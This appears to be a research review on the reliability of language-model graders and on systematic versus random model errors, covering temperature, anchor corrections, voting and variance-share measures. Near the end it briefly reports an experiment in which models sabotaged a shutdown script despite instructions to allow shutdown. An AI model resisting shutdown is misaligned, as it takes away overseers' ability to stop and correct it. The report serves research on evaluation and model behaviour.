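The error should level off quickly because the offset is estimated by averaging. Suppose a grader's disagreements about particular essays have a standard deviation of 159 points. An offset estimated from *n* anchors will then be wrong by about 159/√*n* points, or 50 points for 10 anchors and 16 for 100. Adding the squares of the two errors and taking the square root gives total errors of 167 and 160, as in the table. Even if the offset were known perfectly, an error of about 159 points would remain.

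Fitting a straight line can also correct a grader that uses too narrow a range of scores. On average, the graders gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this pattern comes from error in the human scores, because the essays people scored highest include some they overrated. Sunkavalli checked this on the English essays by sorting them by one human rater's scores and comparing the graders with the other rater's. The narrowing remained on two tasks but was absent on a third and reversed on the fourth.

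The error that remains after correction is large for decisions about individual students. With a pass mark of 600, and taking the human scores as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so the share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%.

A grader's severity would matter less in reinforcement learning methods that subtract the average reward of each group of answers, because a constant offset cancels out. The errors that the anchors did not remove are disagreements about particular answers, and these do not cancel out.

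### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The sampling temperature *T* changes the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a grader's next token has an 80% chance of being "yes" and a 20% chance of being "no", or odds of 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 4², or 16 to 1, so the chance of "yes" is 94%. At 0.7, it is 88%.

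At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the output should be the same every time, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Output from models on a provider's servers can still vary slightly, because the order of calculations and the way the servers group requests can change the rounding.

Sunkavalli rescored 125 essays at temperature zero with 11 graders. The temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, and one grader became completely consistent. But no grader's average severity changed by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

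Other studies have found the same contrast. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model rate how flattering 30 chatbot responses were, on a scale from −10 to +10. It rated each response five times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average standard deviation between repeats rose with temperature, from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01. The rank correlation with the intended level of flattery stayed at about 0.88, although the responses were easy to rank because they were meant to be strongly flattering, neutral or strongly dismissive. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that two graders' agreement with people hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, and that the choice of grading scale made more difference.

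Setting a grader's temperature to zero hides its uncertainty without removing its errors. Suppose that at temperature 1, a grader wrongly answers "yes" 60% of the time on one item and 5% of the time on another. At temperature zero, it is always wrong on the first item and always right on the second, so asking again doesn't reveal that its answers to the first were nearly evenly split at temperature 1.

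If the verdict is a single token, temperature zero gives the verdict that would win a vote over unlimited repeats. But if the grader reasons before its verdict, temperature zero follows one line of reasoning, taking the most likely token at each step, and that reasoning may not end in the verdict the grader reaches most often.

### New samples, new wordings and new versions

A repeat can change only the random draw, or it can also change the instructions or the model. Sunkavalli's audit has figures for several such changes:

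| What changes | Effect in the audit |
| --- | --- |
| Random draw only | One score varies with a standard deviation of about 43 points |
| Rubric reworded, Portuguese | The order of severity reverses for about 3 of 55 pairs of graders |
| Rubric reworded, English | The order reverses for about 12 of 55 pairs |
| One overall score instead of five | A grader's average moves by up to about 140 points |
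| Newer model version | The average moves by 19 to 133 points |

The number of reversed pairs follows from the rank correlation between the two wordings, which is 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. So a team could rely on one wording to show which graders are strict in Portuguese, but not in English.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4, but version 4.6 was 133 points stricter than 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays brings this false decline to within about 13 points of zero in 95% of cases.

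Just detecting such a shift takes less work. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, would take about 100 essays.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied wording in a different task. Two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of chatbot responses, 50 times per pair at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts differed from its most frequent verdict on the same pair. For ten of the pairs, Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases, but each majority came from only 20 calls, so some close ones might have changed without any rewording.

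At temperature zero, 2.8% of one model's verdicts and 7.9% of the other's still differed from the most frequent one. Yagubyan attributes this to small variations in how the provider runs the models. But the main experiment also shuffled the order of the two responses. If the temperature-zero test did too, a model that favors one position would change its verdict when the order changed.

Yagubyan estimates that, on average, a majority of 11 calls matches the majority of 50 calls 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 calls are not enough. Repeated calls help find a grader's most common answer, but the study had no correct answers to compare it with.

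The order of the responses can greatly affect how consistent a grader appears in a repeat test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested graders on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is objectively correct. Qwen 3 8B picked the correct response 64.5% of the time. When it judged the same pairs again in the same order, its verdicts hardly changed (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98). Reversing the order changed 36.7% of its verdicts.

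These figures suggest that nearly all of the model's errors would recur if the order stayed fixed. If the order were reversed, about half would recur, assuming that the model is equally accurate in both orders and never declares a tie. Reversing the order changes the verdict on 36.7% of pairs, and the model is wrong in one of the two orders on each of these, so they contribute half of 36.7%, or about 18 points, to its error rate of 35.5%. The other 17 points come from pairs that it gets wrong in both orders.

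Nearly all the errors therefore count as systematic when a labeling run always presents each pair in the same order. Judging each pair in both orders would expose about half of them, because the two verdicts would conflict.

### Why some studies find low self-agreement and others high

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about graders' consistency than Sunkavalli did. They ran three open models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. The accuracy figures below average the results for consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%:

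| Grader | Alpha between runs | One run | Majority of three | No sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes graders less accurate. However, the loss is at most 0.7 points compared with a single sampled run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. The loss is clearer compared with a majority vote of three runs, at 1.4 to 3 points.

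Even these inconsistent graders seem to have repeated most of their errors. On a yes/no task, chance disagreement cannot exceed 50%, so Llama's alpha of 0.33 means that two of its runs disagreed on at most 34% of the summaries. Random error can contribute at most half of that, or 17 points, to its error rate of about 41%. At least 59% of Llama's errors would therefore recur, as would at least 69% of DeepSeek-R1's and 74% of Qwen 3's. These estimates are rough because they treat the averaged accuracy as ordinary accuracy, but they fit the small gains from voting.

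Self-agreement also depended on what the models were grading. When they rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent about fluency. Self-agreement was lower still on MT-Bench, where a grader compares two chatbot conversations and can declare a tie, with alpha ranging from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the pairs.

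Two 2026 studies found high self-agreement but weak agreement with people. Norman and colleagues measured self-agreement for 17 graders on MT-Bench. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models rate 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each:

| | Haldar and Hockenmaier | Norman and colleagues | Tiwari |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Compare two conversations | Compare two conversations | Rate one response |
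| Scale | A, B or tie | A, B or tie | 0 to 100 |
| Graders | 3 open models | 17 open and commercial models | 2 small open models |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0 | Not reported |
| Self-agreement | Alpha 0.27 to 0.56 | Alpha 0.89 to 0.99 | Same score all three times on 92% and 97% of responses |
| Agreement with people | Alpha 0.24 to 0.43 | Kappa 0.38 to 0.51 | Correlation 0.34 and 0.28 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier used the same benchmark as Norman and colleagues, so the task is unlikely to explain the difference in their results. Temperature probably explains much of it. Llama 3.1 had an alpha of 0.27 at a temperature of 0.6, while the closely related Llama 3.3 had 0.95 at zero. But Haldar and Hockenmaier also asked for an explanation before each verdict, which gives random choices more chances to affect it. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could.

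Tiwari's result is harder to interpret without the temperature. Identical scores on a 100-point scale would be unremarkable if the graders ran at a temperature near zero or used only a few round numbers. The graders' weak agreement with people is easier to interpret. Noise in the human ratings can't explain it, because nine people rated every response and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. Llama 3 8B was the more consistent of the two graders but the less accurate, rating responses 23 points too high on average, compared with 10 points for Qwen 2.5 7B.

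Equally consistent graders can also look unequal when one set of items varies more in quality than another. When Yagubyan's graders scored single responses from 1 to 10, repeats had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or about 7% of the range, compared with 4% for Sunkavalli's essays. But repeats accounted for 45% of the variance in Yagubyan's scores, partly because nearly all the responses were good and scored above 9 on average. If the responses had differed in quality as much as the essays did, the same scatter would have accounted for only about 24% of the variance.

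In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows a similar problem with KR-20, a coefficient that needs only one round of grading and measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 science answers against lists of ten points, and Zhu knew which points each answer contained. KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect grader would have looked just as unreliable. In simulations with the model's actual error rate of 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

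Comparing the verdicts with the truth was far more informative. The model marked 10.4% of the missing points as present, but only 0.1% of the present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewording those five items might remove more than a quarter of the errors.

In results from Norman and colleagues, equally consistent graders differed widely in validity. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an alpha of 0.98 between runs, but their kappas with the correct answers were 0.29 and 0.84, respectively. Norman and colleagues describe some of the most consistent graders as among the least valid, but these results do not show that consistency is a bad sign.

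## Wrong answers that a model repeats on every sample

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3 8B were equally consistent on JudgeBench, but Gemini was right far more often. A more capable model makes fewer errors, but the errors it still makes may or may not be more stable across samples. Several research groups have studied this by sampling models many times on questions with known answers. Their main results conflict, mostly because they count different things.

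### Errors that survive 15 more samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the questions a model answers wrongly at a sampling temperature of zero and draw 15 more answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. They call an error self-consistent if all 15 answers mean the same as the original wrong one, and inconsistent otherwise. Two answers mean the same if each implies the other.

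Requiring all 15 samples to match is a strict test. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it 15 times in a row only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Many errors classed as "inconsistent" are therefore largely systematic, because the model would repeat the same wrong answer most of the times it was asked.

Tan and colleagues applied the test to nine models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on SciQ and a set of trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

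The number can stay constant even if large and small models fail on different questions. A larger model may learn the right answer to some questions that a smaller one always gets wrong, and become consistently wrong on others where the smaller one's answers varied. The count also includes questions whose reference answer is wrong. A small model may guess at such a question, but a large model that has learned the true answer will give it every time, and this will be counted as a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of the automatic gradings and disagreed with only one, but that mainly tests the grader rather than the reference answers.

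### Why a disagreement detector fell below chance

Many tools for catching a model's errors sample it several times and treat disagreement as a warning sign. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Tan and colleagues tested it along with other detectors and scored each by its AUROC. This is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

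These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier on the model's internal features | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's features | 0.87 | 0.94 |

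Semantic entropy did worse than chance because the test selects errors that, by definition, show almost no disagreement between samples, while some right answers do show disagreement. Suppose every self-consistent error has an entropy of exactly zero and a share *f* of the right answers has more. A wrong answer's entropy is then either equal to a right answer's or lower, so the AUROC is (1 − *f*)/2. If only 8% of right answers vary, the AUROC is 0.46. The result doesn't mean that agreement is a sign of error in general.

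Adding a second model helped more than drawing further samples from the first could. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Some of this difference must come from Llama's greater ability, since it is five times as large. But smaller models also helped. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter version raised it to 0.879. These classifiers need anchor labels because they learn from answers already marked right or wrong.

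### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models of different sizes often differ in training too, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in their errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the model works through the problem at length before it answers. Althoubi used versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems.

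The study measures how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a problem, and *nₐ* of them are the particular answer *a*, the chance that two of them match is

*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose two of eight samples are right, four say 12, one says 15 and one says 20. Then *C* is (4 × 3 + 0 + 0)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different. Problems with fewer than two wrong answers do not count.

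The average chance of a match was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, on | 8B, off | 32B, on | 32B, off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

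The multiple-choice figures include more chance matches. With four options, only three are wrong, so two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

Reasoning also changes which problems enter the average. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems without reasoning but to only 25 with it, and those 25 are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that had at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. One benchmark had too few such problems for the larger model, but the other nine comparisons all showed an increase, with a median of 0.12.

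All nine comparisons show the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparisons share two sets of weights and many of the same problems, and only three have a 95% interval that excludes zero, although Althoubi's text counts four. Althoubi also reports that the 8B model produced 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. This adds little evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

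The study does not establish why the remaining errors are more alike. One plausible reason is that careful working removes arithmetic slips, which can produce many different wrong answers, but leaves misreadings of the problem, which produce the same wrong answer each time.

### Fewer questions on which a vote can fail

A vote is less likely to correct wrong answers when they match. If the right answer appears in three of eight samples, it wins when the five wrong answers are all different but loses when four of them are the same.

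Althoubi looked at problems where one to three of the eight samples were right. For the 8B model, the vote was right on 6.7% of these problems with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. So few problems qualified that these differences could be due to chance.

But reasoning also made such problems rarer. The share of problems with at most three right answers out of eight averaged 13.6% with reasoning and 36.9% without. It fell in all ten comparisons, and each of the ten differences was statistically clear. On MATH-500 the two effects nearly canceled out:

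| Model | One sample wrong | Vote of eight wrong | Share of error left after the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, reasoning off | 15.6% | 10.6% | 68% |
| 8B, reasoning on | 5.2% | 3.6% | 69% |
| 32B, reasoning off | 14.6% | 10.2% | 70% |
| 32B, reasoning on | 4.2% | 3.0% | 71% |

Reasoning removed about two thirds of both the error that a vote can correct and the error that it cannot. If systematic error means the error left after a vote, its share of the total hardly changed, even though the wrong answers became more alike. Both can be true because *C* does not account for how often the model is right.

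Agreement between samples was a slightly worse guide to correctness when reasoning was on. For the 8B model, its AUROC over all answers fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other benchmarks. These figures are still far above 0.5 because they cover all errors, not only the self-consistent ones. Althoubi also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to confident-looking answers. None of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote, and the weighting changed the result in only 1.5% of cases.

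A model can often be wrong on hard questions even when most of its samples agree. Althoubi cites measurements by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Students in a graduate course collected the data without recording the exact model versions, so the figure is approximate.

### Longer reasoning and a larger share of variance

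Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model reasons, the more of its error comes from variance, which sounds like the opposite of Althoubi's conclusion. Their main results use log loss rather than squared error or the main answer. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

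To split this loss, they need an average of the model's answers to a question. For each option, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities it received across the samples, then rescale these means to add up to 1. Then:

error = average log loss of the samples

squared bias = log loss of the averaged answer

variance = error − squared bias

Suppose two samples on a yes/no question give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their log losses are 0.105 and 0.916, so the error is the average, 0.511. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.245 for the wrong one. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.71 and 0.29. The squared bias is −log 0.71 = 0.342, and the variance is the remaining 0.169, or 33% of the error.

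Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The share of error due to variance was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. In a test where models fixed software faults, with error measured as squared error over the program's tests, this share also rose with the number of actions.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To rule it out, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. The variance share was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long argument may justify more of the options than a short one can. The extra variation would then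 come from the questions rather than the models. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a model that switches between two options may write more before it settles on one.

Their test of reasoning budgets suggests that length itself is not the cause. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This probably has a limit. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues, who made models continue reasoning past the point where they would have stopped and found that the models' answers became more varied and less accurate.

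These results are compatible with Althoubi's. Hägele and colleagues compared long and short reasoning, while Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning. The two studies also measured different things. If a model gives the right answer to a question five times in eight and the same wrong answer the other three times, its wrong answers always match, so *C* is 1. But 62.5% of its squared error is variance, because it switches between the right answer and the wrong one.

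The results for model size are less clear. On the easier questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the variance share fell as the Qwen3 models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between capability and the variance share "inconsistent".

### A measure that rises when errors become rare

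Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object to the measure itself. In the tests of model size, each sample is a single letter, so it gives one option a probability of 1 and the rest 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replace each 0 with 10⁻¹². Every wrong sample then has an error of about 27.6, and the geometric mean puts nearly all its weight on the most frequent answer. If that answer is right, the squared bias is close to zero and nearly all of the question's error counts as variance.

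Graham and colleagues show this with made-up answers to a question with three options, sampled nine times. The last column below applies the squared-error arithmetic to the same answers, dividing half the disagreement by the error rate:

| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Variance share, log loss | Variance share, squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
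| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score. A model that answers at random gets a slightly lower incoherence score than one that leans toward the right answer.

Only part of this comes from the log loss. The squared-error version also gives 0.89 in the top row, because any measure of the variance share is high when errors are rare. Labeler A, whose errors are purely random, has a variance share of 80% at an error rate of 20%. If its error rate fell to 10%, the share would rise to 90% even though its answers would be steadier. The two versions differ much more in the third row, where the log-loss version counts as variance everything that a vote would correct. That choice is defensible, but "incoherence" is a misleading name for it.

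Over a whole set of questions, the log-loss share is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's main answer divided by the number that are wrong. It can therefore rise while a model becomes more consistent, as in this invented example:

| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions it always gets wrong, the same way | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of error, averaged over all questions | 46% | 14.5% |
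| Samples that differ from the main answer | 6% | 4.5% |
| Variance share, log loss | 13% | 31% |

Here, on the questions each model usually gets right, the small model gets 10% of samples wrong and the large model gets 5% wrong. The large model is more accurate and more consistent, but its variance share is more than twice as high because it has far fewer stable errors.

Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures:

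- the entropy of the answers
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the main answer
- how often the model is wrong on a question it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The log-loss share rose for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. All four measures also fell on GPQA.

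These metrics measure how much a model's answers vary, so they cannot refute a claim about what share of its error comes from variance. But they show that a rise in that share is not evidence that larger models contradict themselves more.

The finding about reasoning length is better supported. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, which should generally lower the log-loss share, but the share rose. When the samples for each question were split in half, the two halves had similar accuracy, so the measure's link to accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference between them either. Hägele and colleagues also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, which avoids most of the problem with zeros. They found similar patterns with squared error.

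A short search in December 2026 found no reply to Graham and colleagues. The Hot Mess team had answered an earlier critic, RobertM, whose February post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* made the related point that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure describes what errors look like, regardless of how many there are. He called incoherence's link with model size complex and its link with length "extremely robust". Another comment from the team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Neither reply addresses how the formula treats a question whose main answer is right.

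### Size, amount and share

Tan et al. and Graham et al. agree that larger models' answers vary less from sample to sample. Whether larger models also make fewer stable errors is less certain. The number of stable errors barely changed with model size in Tan et al.'s study, but bias fell as models grew in Hägele et al.'s tests. The result may depend on the kind of question. SciQ and trivia questions mostly ask for facts, and a model that has learned a false one will repeat it, whereas a better model can work out the answers to many harder test questions.

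The strict 15-sample test could also hide a decline in stable error, because it does not count a wrong answer that the model gives 14 times out of 15. If a larger model gives that answer slightly more often, the test may start counting it as stable even though the model's behavior has hardly changed.

The results on shares of error are easier to reconcile. Tan and colleagues found that a growing share of the errors on factual questions was stable. Hägele and colleagues found the same on the easier MMLU questions, where the variance share fell with model size. The variance share may rise on the hardest questions, but the trend is noisiest and the criticism of the measure matters most on those questions.

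More capable models don't consistently make more stable or less stable errors. But on factual questions, disagreement between samples will probably reveal a smaller share of the errors that remain after a team moves to a larger labeler.

### Ambiguous questions and indifference

Answers can also vary for reasons that have little to do with a model's ability. Graham and colleagues point to two: ambiguity and indifference. If a question has several reasonable readings, a model may choose a different one each time. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models working through a series of problems often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems.

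Forcing a model to choose between options can hide that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries, and the models' choices varied from sample to sample. Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to such comparisons, and GPT-4o chose it every time. Similarly, if a grader has to pick the better of two equally good answers, its verdicts may look like random error, although the right verdict would have been a tie.

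Ambiguous instructions and ties between equally good answers don't always make a model's answers vary across samples. The model may read the instruction the same way every time, or always pick the first of the tied answers.

To leave as little room as possible for these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that each have one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious good answer. One example is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question and used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort the answers into groups that contradict each other. They measured the spread across groups by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in a group. It is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups.

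Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89. When asked to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times.

The extra training had also lowered that version's score in school mathematics from 94% to 78%, so part of its inconsistency may reflect lost ability. But several other specially trained versions contradicted themselves more than the ordinary models did without any such loss.

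The low entropy of the ordinary models suggests that ambiguity and indifference may cause some of the variation found in other tests. It doesn't show how much, because these questions are also easier than GPQA or competition mathematics, and Graham and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which ones were clear. Entropy also doesn't measure whether an answer is right.
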